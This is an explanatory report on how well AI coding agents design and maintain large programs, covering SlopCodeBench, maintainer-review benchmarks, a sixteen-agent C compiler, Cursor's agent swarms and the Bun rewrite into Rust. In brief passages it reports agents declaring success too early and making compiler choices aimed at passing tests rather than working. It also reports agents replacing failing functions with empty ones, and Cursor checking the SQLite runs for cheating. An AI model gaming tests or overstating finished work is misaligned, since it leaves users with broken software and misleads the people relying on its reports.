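The flat layout may have suited the task. Separate files help when people work on a program together for years, and the median original project had 22 contributors and 646 recorded changes. An agent working alone for a few hours on a program that nobody will extend needs them much less.

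These models date from early 2026, and some later models write more. In August 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reported that Claude Opus 5 made the wordiest changes of the models it tested, at 1.65 times the median for the same task. It found that no such habit predicted whether a model would solve a task.

### SlopCodeBench: making agents live with their own designs

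A design that works for one version of a program may be a poor basis for the next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints.

At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. When it finishes, the researchers run hidden tests and measure the code, but don't tell the agent the results. A new session then starts with the existing code and the next specification, but without the earlier conversation, which puts the agent in the position of Naur's second group of programmers.

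In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find fixed text and simple patterns in Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++. The third must match the structure of the code as well as its text, the fourth must be able to correct what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of it for the second version and again for the fifth. The specifications describe only what a user or another program can observe, so the agent chooses the internal structure, and it has to do so without seeing the later specifications.

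Orlanski and colleagues report three main solve rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint only if the program passes every test, including those from all earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate excludes the earlier tests. The core rate covers only tests of behaviour that the current specification states or shows explicitly, and excludes error handling and less obvious cases.

### How the benchmark measures decay

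The first measure of code quality, structural erosion, is meant to detect agents that keep adding logic to functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent routes through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop typically adds 1. Each function *f* gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC), and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

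mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 3, and one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 together, and the large one has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Erosion is therefore 200 ÷ 320, or about 0.63. If the agent split the large function into five with a complexity of about 5 each, erosion would fall to zero, whether or not the split made sense.

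The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines of code

The paper used 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, and a line that breaks several rules counts once.

### Agents' code beside human code

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77 per cent of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5 per cent. In one run, Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options with a nearly identical pair of branches.

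For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

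The averages are more informative than the rates of increase, because a step is a checkpoint for the agents and a sampled change for the human projects, and the two may involve very different amounts of work. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had an average erosion of 0.33, slightly below the largest projects' average. The gap in the averages between agents and human projects therefore does not come from comparing agents only with famous, carefully reviewed software.

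### Prompts that ask for better code

The standard prompt told agents only to implement the specification and keep track of the libraries they used. Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts on three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. The other included a similar list and also told the agent to plan before coding and tidy the code afterwards.

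Both prompts made the code much cleaner. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with the list of bad habits and to 0.29 with the planning prompt, both below the human average. Much of the gap between agents and people therefore depends on what the user asks for. The code started cleaner, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

Cleaner code did not lead to more complete programs. GPT-5.5's strict solve rate fell from 14.8 per cent to 9.2 per cent with the list (11 fewer checkpoints out of 196) and 8.2 per cent with the planning prompt (13 fewer). Across the three models, the rate fell by an average of 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points respectively. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they are no evidence that planning in advance helps an agent meet requirements it has not yet seen. The planning prompt combined several instructions, so the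 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the plan.

### The latest SlopCodeBench scores

By November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed 34 runs, including much newer models:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
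| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The best strict rate has risen only from 29 checkpoints to 32 since GPT-5.5, while scores on MirrorCode and NL2Repo-Bench have risen steeply. The best agents pass all the core tests at about 70 per cent of checkpoints, so the basic features can't be the main obstacle. That share falls by more than half when the less obvious tests for the same checkpoint also count, and about half of the remainder is lost when tests from earlier checkpoints count too. An agent that misses one odd case at the first checkpoint and never fixes it fails the strict test at every later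 checkpoint.

Many small oversights would produce this pattern, as the reliability explanation predicts. The tests may also account for some of the plateau, because agents have to infer cases that the specification leaves unstated, and in the code-search problem they have to work out one sorting rule from an example. The benchmark's creators reviewed every problem and judged it solvable in principle, but no model has completed one yet.

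Code quality has improved more than the strict rate, though not consistently. Opus 5.5 produced much less eroded code at the higher effort setting than at the medium one, but it also solved three fewer checkpoints and cost four times as much. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at extra-high effort is below the human average, but the leaderboard's verbosity figures are hard to interpret. By definition, verbosity can't be lower than the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern, yet a separate column lists that share as 0.83 for this model.

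### Judging whether code is good enough to accept

Formulas miss much of what experienced programmers care about, such as whether a change fits the rest of a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed agents' bug fixes. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of these. METR adjusted the agents' scores to allow for this inconsistency, but the agents' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. The maintainers could reject a change because it did not work or broke other code, so poor quality accounts for only part of the gap.

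Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* automates this kind of review. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with short, informal instructions like messages from a colleague. A solution counts towards the basic solve rate if it passes prepared tests and, for new features, further tests that another agent adapts to the solution. To count towards the "tasteful" solve rate, it must also satisfy a list of criteria for the task, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions and compare well enough with an expert's solution.

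Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the last two points, and their scores are averaged. The criteria include whether the change is as small as it could be, whether it uses the project's existing libraries and whether its level of abstraction is right. Any average above 2 out of 5 passes, a low threshold that was calibrated against human reviewers.

In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest tasteful solve rate, at 39.3 per cent. Its basic rate was 61.8 per cent, so more than a third of its working solutions failed on quality. GPT-6 Astra had a tasteful solve rate of 36.8 per cent and a basic rate of 60.0 per cent.

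Exact scores depend heavily on the evaluation method. GPT-5.5's tasteful solve rate on Senior SWE-Bench was 15.9 per cent on 7 July (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*) and 29.5 per cent by 30 July (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Between those dates, the benchmark moved from one judge to two, increased the number of runs and changed which tasks counted. The new judges can't explain the rise, because they lowered scores by about 4 per cent on average.

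In early July, Fable 5 had a tasteful solve rate of 45.0 per cent on tasks that asked for a new feature, compared with 29.1 per cent on all tasks, which also included finding the causes of bugs. These results do not suggest that open-ended design is hardest for agents, but the new features were for systems whose architecture already existed.

*CodeTaste* provides more direct evidence of a weakness in design. It tests refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Agents refactored well when the instructions were detailed. When the instructions named only an area to improve, agents often failed to find the changes that human developers had chosen. They came closer when they had to propose a change before implementing it. The planning explanation predicts this pattern, but a refactoring that differs from the developers' choice could be just as good.

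### Does untidy code cause later failures?

Resemblance to human code is a questionable standard, because people organise code partly for their own limits of memory and attention. A fairer test is whether the next change becomes harder. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between a program's erosion and the tests it passed at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Erosion predicted the next checkpoint's cost slightly better (0.167). The number of lines was a better predictor of both tests passed (−0.212) and cost (0.502). Programs are largest at the late checkpoints, which may be harder anyway, so these correlations do not show that size causes failure.

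Two studies compared results on the same later task in agent-written and human-written code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Across 1,996 pairs, its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on its own code.

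The cause was mostly errors the agent had already made. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points failed at least one test from an earlier change. Where the starting point passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers'. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 6.1, so the difference could be due to chance, but bad structure is unlikely to have lowered the agents' scores by much.

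Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that code rewritten by an agent can be harder for an agent to work on than the original, even when it passes the same tests. They deleted the bodies of selected functions from existing projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted a further task on both the rewritten and the original code. The agent did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

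The filtering may have exaggerated the gap somewhat, because Patel and colleagues also excluded rewrites that already solved the second task. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are older than most on the current SlopCodeBench leaderboard.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether code that passes its tests can still hinder later work, but neither identifies complexity as the main cause. Patel and colleagues found that standard complexity measures generally did not explain the failures. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained them better. These are differences in behaviour that the first set of tests missed, so they resemble the inherited errors in Pan and colleagues' study more than a poor division into modules.

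This evidence weakens the case against flat, short programs, at least when agents will do the later work, but it leaves the question open for larger designs. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' study affected one file and 17 lines, and Patel and colleagues kept the original functions' names and inputs, so in both studies human developers had already decided most of the architecture. Neither study had people make the later changes. SlopCodeBench leaves the architecture to the agent, but it has no human-built version of each program for the same agent to extend at the next checkpoint.

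## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

Few experts have examined the code that agents write for benchmarks, and most of those programs are small. A much larger program, a C compiler, has had closer scrutiny because its full source history is public. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust.

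Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked for an optimising compiler that used no outside code, supported several types of processor, behaved like the GCC compiler and could build the Linux kernel. He had already used the project to test earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

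### How the agents worked

Claude Code normally stops after a while and waits for the user. Carlini ran it inside a script that started a new session with the same prompt whenever the last one ended. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. An agent could still declare success too early, but the next session would carry on. Each session began without the earlier conversation, so he told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project.

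Each of the sixteen agents had its own container and its own copy of the repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished a task, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and removed its claim. The agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents could generally resolve the conflicts themselves.

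No agent was in charge, and the agents could communicate only through the shared repository. Most picked whatever problem seemed the most obvious next step. Carlini gave a few agents permanent jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation or making the compiler faster. One agent criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and reorganised the code.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of the finished compiler, not counting Carlini's time. The model generated 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 per line. A line of code usually takes ten or twenty tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, commands, documentation and code the agents later replaced.

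### What the compiler could build

The compiler could build a working version of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also build the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video converter FFmpeg and the game Doom. Carlini reports a pass rate of 99 per cent on most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests".

The compiler also had serious limits. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for this part. The agents had only recently begun work on an assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Both still had bugs, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's versions. The compiler could not build some projects, and the programs it did build ran more slowly than the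 same programs built by GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

Outside users found more problems. Within hours of the release, one reported that the first example in the instructions, a program that prints a single line, did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler could not find two standard files.

Three days after the release, *CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested the compiler on the kernel and SQLite. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files in a standard x86 version of the kernel without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. This may not contradict Carlini's result, because the test appears to have used the agents' own assembler for these files, whereas his demonstration used GCC's.

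SQLite built with the agents' compiler gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to run a set of queries that took 10.3 seconds when it was built with GCC without optimisation. One query took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047, accounting for nearly all of the time. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to slow code in a loop that runs about a billion times. That explanation cannot be complete, because if each pass takes four times as long, a billion passes also take only four times as long. GCC's version also could not have made a billion passes in 0.047 seconds. The slow version was probably doing far more work, perhaps because a compiler fault had disabled one of SQLite's shortcuts.

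The project's own description, Anthropic's *CCC*, is more favourable. It lists the agents' assembler and linker as the default, and reports that PostgreSQL passes all 237 regression tests without any outside tools. But Opus 4.6 wrote all but one paragraph of it, and in that paragraph a human warns that nobody has validated the code and that the documentation may make false claims. One may be the claim that the compiler generates debugging information, because *CCC vs GCC* found that information missing.

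### The human work on tests

According to the same human-written paragraph, a person guided the agents by writing tests but never helped them debug or gave them feedback on code quality. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He argued that the tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source projects, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them.

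He also adapted the tests' output to the agents' weaknesses. Long output would fill the context window, so the tests printed a few lines at most and saved the details in a file. Each error appeared on one line with the word "ERROR", so an agent could find it with a simple text search. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests because they had no sense of time, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each agent, which let it tell whether a change had broken something. Sixteen independent samples of 10 per cent would cover about 81 per cent of the tests.

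All of these measures deal with limited context and unnoticed errors rather than bad design. Carlini considered them important, which gives some support to the reliability explanation, but he did not report a run without them, so it is unclear how much they helped.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader who objected that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all the agents got stuck. This is a fair description of the project as a whole. The agents wrote all the code but depended on a person to tell them, through the tests, what was still wrong with it.

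### GCC as an oracle

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, dividing the work had been easy, because each agent could choose a different failing test. Once they were passing 99 per cent of the tests, each could work on a different open-source project. But compiling the kernel was a single task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

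Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A compiler can translate each file of a C program separately, and code from two compatible compilers can usually run together. His new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

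Suppose the agents' compiler handles 100 files and mistranslates one of them. If each new build rules out half the remaining files, seven builds are enough to find the faulty one. Each agent had a different random selection of files, so the agents could work on different faults at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further search to identify these.

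In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, an agent can learn the correct behaviour from the original program. The compiler agents could also use GCC to work out where to look for a fault, which split one huge problem into many small ones. Splitting the problem this way is a form of planning, and Carlini did it rather than the agents. This is some evidence for the planning explanation, but the agents had no coordinator and no way to discuss the problem, so their failure to split it themselves may be due as much to the harness as to the model.

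An existing system can also serve as a specification that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting in Rust the Python service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but checking it was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that its tests don't cover. Anthropic compared the new version with the old one and had teams of agents find and fix the differences.

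### Which design decisions the agents made

Carlini's request specified some of the architecture but didn't explain how to build it. He asked for the compiler to translate each program into a standard intermediate form, static single assignment (SSA), before producing machine code. In SSA form, each variable receives a value in only one place, which makes the program easier to optimise.

| | Decided by Carlini | Left to the agents |
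|---|---|---|
| Overall design | Rust, no outside code, support for several types of processor | Modules, interfaces and data structures |
| Intermediate form | SSA | Its details and the optimisations that use it |
| Order of work | Which tests and projects to attempt | The next task for each agent |
| Kernel faults | How to isolate them | How to fix them |
| Code quality | Special agents for duplicate code and structure | What to change |

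Chris Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, found that the first major change to the repository already contained the basic structure of the whole compiler. This is evidence that agents can work from an overall design.

In a second review, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), an experienced compiler writer doubted that the agents had designed so much themselves and guessed that people had given the model a detailed specification of the interfaces between the compiler's stages. The reviewer had not seen the prompts, and the guess conflicts with Carlini's account. The reviewer also took the long design notes in each folder for edited prompts, but according to the project's own description, the model wrote them.

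### What two compiler experts found in the code

Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, and Clang, the C compiler based on it. He considered the agents' compiler real progress because the agents had kept a whole system coherent instead of just writing good individual functions. He praised the design documents and found that the main choices followed well-established practice. He thought the compiler resembled "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

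Lattner also found nothing new in the compiler. Its intermediate form closely resembles LLVM's, and even some instruction names are the same. He believes the model learned from the code of LLVM and GCC and effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He did not consider this a fault, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. The second reviewer also suspected copying at first, because the code was so well organised, but searched for some of its comments and found no matches. That makes word-for-word copying less likely but does not rule out translation.

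Lattner's main criticism was that several choices seemed designed to pass the tests rather than to work in general. Lattner gave three examples:

- The optimiser works on the text of the finished assembly code instead of a structured form of the program, and the parts that generate code for different processors are poorly organised.
- The parser recovers badly from errors in a program and handles some unusual cases wrongly.
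- The compiler does not seem to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions, and instead has what its tests need built in.

He considered the last of these the most serious, but he may have been only partly right about it. The error message from the failed one-line program shows that the compiler was reading one of the system's header files when it could not find two others.

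The second review provides clearer evidence of gaps in the tests. The compiler handled many rare features of C correctly, but it accepted programs that the language forbids, such as those that declare the same variable twice in the same scope. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* suggests that the model learned mainly from valid programs. Carlini's tests could also be the cause, because projects such as SQLite and Linux contain few such errors, so a compiler can build them without checking for any. The reviewer also found that the code for one common optimisation had no effect in a few trials. Tests that check only the compiled program's output would miss this fault.

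### Why new features began to break old ones

Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change. He then tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and bug fixes still often broke code that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

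Under the planning explanation, a bad architecture makes later changes harder. The faults Lattner found in the optimiser and code generators could well have had this effect, because an optimiser that depends on the exact text of the assembly can fail when another part of the compiler changes that text. But the reliability explanation also fits. By then, an agent had to find its way around 100,000 lines of code in each new session, and any of the sixteen agents could break something that another had just finished.

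### How much a compiler can show

A C compiler is an unusually well-specified project. The language has a public standard and large test suites, and any valid C program can serve as another test. Textbooks and open-source compilers provide decades of tested designs, so the agents did not have to discover that a compiler needs a parser, an intermediate form and a code generator. Lattner points out that compilers suit AI particularly well because they have clear layers, consistent names and an obvious test of success.

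The project therefore shows that agents can work for two weeks from a precise specification and combine the results into one large system. It is much weaker evidence that they could design a system from an open-ended goal.

It is also a single run, by a researcher at the company that makes the model, on a task he had already tried with earlier models. The public code is a useful safeguard, because it let outsiders find faults that Carlini's tests had missed.

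### Later compilers

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, includes a similar project. An agent must write a C compiler in Rust that matches GCC on about 900 test programs, more than 780 of which it can see. This task leaves less of the design open, because the instructions list the compiler's stages and even name the type of parser.

A more open attempt used a much cheaper model. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash to write a C compiler in Rust from scratch. The specification covered the version of C, the commands, two kinds of x86 processor and the outside test suites, but not the layout of the code. Some agents managed others and reviewed their changes, and each folder could have a file recording its interfaces for later agents. People set the milestones and started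 the second of the project's two phases.

After 123 hours, the compiler had about 220,000 lines of Rust and had cost $44.38 in tokens, about 1/450 of what Carlini's cost. It passed all 220 tests in one standard suite and 32 of 36 in another, and it could build SQLite. The costs are not directly comparable, because this compiler supports fewer types of processor and the reported tests do not include the Linux kernel.

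In one test, the agents were also better than Carlini's at keeping their repairs intact. On 100 randomly generated C programs, the compiler at first passed 61, failed to compile 29 and mistranslated six. The other four timed out with both this compiler and Clang. After repairs, it passed 93, and the other seven timed out with both compilers. All 93 still passed after a later revision. But one recheck of 100 programs is a small sample, and Huang and colleagues did not run the same model without managers or interface files, so the result doesn't show which of these helped.

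The same model solved almost none of Lolbench's tasks without structural guidance, so its success with the compiler suggests that writing a standard kind of program from scratch, with good tests, can be much easier for an agent than adding a feature to a system it doesn't know.

A proof can check a compiler more thoroughly than any set of tests. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program should. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one expert directed a team of agents that moved CompCert from its original proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean, in about six weeks. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, only three gave technical direction, while 88.8 per cent concerned workflow and coordination. The agents needed so little technical help partly because they could follow the original compiler, including its architecture.

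## Projects run by hundreds of agents

The sixteen agents that wrote the C compiler had no coordinator, and they interfered with one another when they all worked on the same large task. Cursor had similar trouble with many more agents while building its browser, FastRender, and tried several ways of organising them.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

After a single agent failed to build the browser, Lin had an agent divide the work into major pieces and map the dependencies between them. He then manually started agents on the pieces. They got more done, but Lin found the results little better, because the agents could not communicate or comment on the project as a whole.

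The next design gave all the agents equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to ensure that only one agent changed the file at a time, but agents held it too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and did only as much work as two or three.

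Cursor then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but Lin reports that the agents still made only small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or a complete feature, so the work went on for long periods without progress.

The compiler agents also had equal status but got much further, probably because they used separate task files and didn't have to wait for a single lock, and because most of them could easily tell from the failing tests what to do next.

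Cursor's solution was to give the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker carried out one task without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. According to Lin's January post, this solved most of the coordination problems.

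### What the second account changed

Lin's follow-up describes a longer search for a design and a final version without a judge. In the first version with separate roles, a planner set out the whole approach in advance and an executor agent made sure the workers carried it out. This proved too rigid because each cycle lasted as long as its slowest worker, and agents that went in the wrong direction could not change course until the next cycle.

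Cursor therefore merged the planner with the executor. It also removed the judge, because agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to the end. But the combined agent sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself, created only a few narrow tasks, or declared success too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many jobs, from research and planning to reviewing and merging code.

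The final design separated planning from coding again. A root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can give part of the request to a subplanner, which can divide its part further. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and has no information about the larger system. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task, so the planner can revise its plan.

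Cursor also stopped requiring every change to leave the program in working order. Under that rule, a single typing error could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin reports that without the rule, the error rate stayed low and steady, although the code needed a final round of repairs before any release.

### The browser and the other projects

The January post gives results for three projects:

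| Project | Reported result | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | More than a million lines in about a week | Experimental |
| Moving Cursor's own product from one interface library, Solid, to another, React | 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions in over three weeks | Passing automatic checks, but still in need of careful review |
| Video renderer for a forthcoming product | 25 times as fast as before, with smooth zooming | Merged and due to go into production soon |

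Only the video renderer was ready for Cursor to give to users, and Lin describes it as the work of one long-running agent. It therefore provides little evidence about large groups of agents.

The browser involved by far the most agents. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 were running at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. But Lin changed the instructions between runs as he learned what went wrong, so the project as a whole had more human guidance than its final week suggests.

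### Did the browser work?

Two days after the January post, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code did not compile. The compiler found 34 errors, and none of the latest 100 commits (recorded changes) compiled cleanly. A commenter in an online discussion of the post reported that someone had got the browser to compile after two hours of repairs, but that some pages took a minute to load.

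The post by embedding-shapes suggested that the browser had never compiled. The check of 100 commits is weak evidence for that, because the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits could span only six minutes. Lin's tolerance for temporary errors could explain the failures. But Cursor had published the code without a working version or build instructions, so outsiders could not confirm its results.

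Cursor soon added instructions, and on 19 January Willison built the browser on a Mac without trouble. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign beside one of them. Willison's own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. In a demonstration a few days later, the browser displayed pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. JavaScript was off because the agents had disabled their unfinished engine.

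Cursor did not present the browser as a finished product. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, said in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) that he would not replace Chrome with it. Lin told Willison that the goal was to study how the agents worked together.

### Borrowed libraries and a tangled design

The agents relied on existing libraries for parts of the browser. They used libraries to draw graphics and arrange text, which Willison considered obvious choices. They also used Taffy, which implements two of the main CSS layout methods, and page layout is much closer to the core of what they were supposed to build. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed one before the other agents had finished theirs.

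Lin replied that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves, and that Taffy was being removed in a new experiment. He reports that listing forbidden libraries in that later run corrected the problem. The agents also divided the program into many separate packages. This broke much of the code for a few days, but they repaired it, and the program then compiled much faster. So the agents could carry out a major reorganisation, at least when instructed to.

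Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called the original design "uniquely bad", according to Buntz (2026) in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*. He thought it could never support a real web engine and recommended that agents add features only by following patterns that human experts had approved.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, placing it among the worst 5 per cent of systems the firm measures. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because its parts depended too heavily on one another. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a system with a score of 4. The firm sells the software that produced these scores, and it did not have anyone change the browser to test the estimate.

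The scores may also reflect code the agents did not write. Software Improvement Group counts more than 3 million lines, but Buntz reports that a total of this size includes other people's libraries, test files and the agents' notes.

A better specification might well have helped, as Lin argued. But when a request leaves the structure open, choosing an architecture that can grow is part of the builder's job, and the planners here failed to choose one.

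### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

Later in 2026, Cursor tested an improved system on a task with a clearer measure of success. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how agents had to rebuild the SQLite database in Rust from its 835-page manual. They had no source code, tests or internet access and, unlike the agents in ProgramBench, no copy of the original program to run as an oracle. Cursor graded the results with a hidden suite of millions of database queries.

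Lin compared the old and new systems with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new system answered between 73 and 85 per cent of the queries correctly, and the old one between 11 and 77. The new system later reached 100 per cent with all four combinations. Cursor checked the code and logs for cheating and for signs that the agents had built only the features the tests covered.

The suite compares query results, so a perfect score does not show that the new database is fast or that it protects data after a crash. The models had probably also seen SQLite's code in training. Even so, the experiment shows that a group of agents can turn a long written description into a working program without seeing the tests.

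The runs in which Grok 4.5 did all the work show how badly coordination could fail:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

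In the old system, planners that were unaware of one another sometimes designed the same component in different ways. Cursor told planners to make design decisions themselves and never to let two parts of the project decide the same question. Agents also recorded decisions in shared documents, and the compiler could check the code's references to them. Other changes included a neutral agent to settle conflicts, several kinds of review and a way to split overgrown files. Cursor introduced all these changes together, so the results do not show which ones mattered.

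The cost depended heavily on the choice of models. Using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while using Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (The Decoder) reports $20,057 for Claude Fable 5 without a cheaper worker, but Cursor graded that run only informally.

### Rewriting Bun for its existing users

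Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler can prevent many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 took 11 days to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust code that passed the full test suite. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

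Sumner planned most of the work. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, and the model turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched for repeated mistakes, such as agents replacing functions that did not compile with empty ones, and fixed them by changing the instructions.

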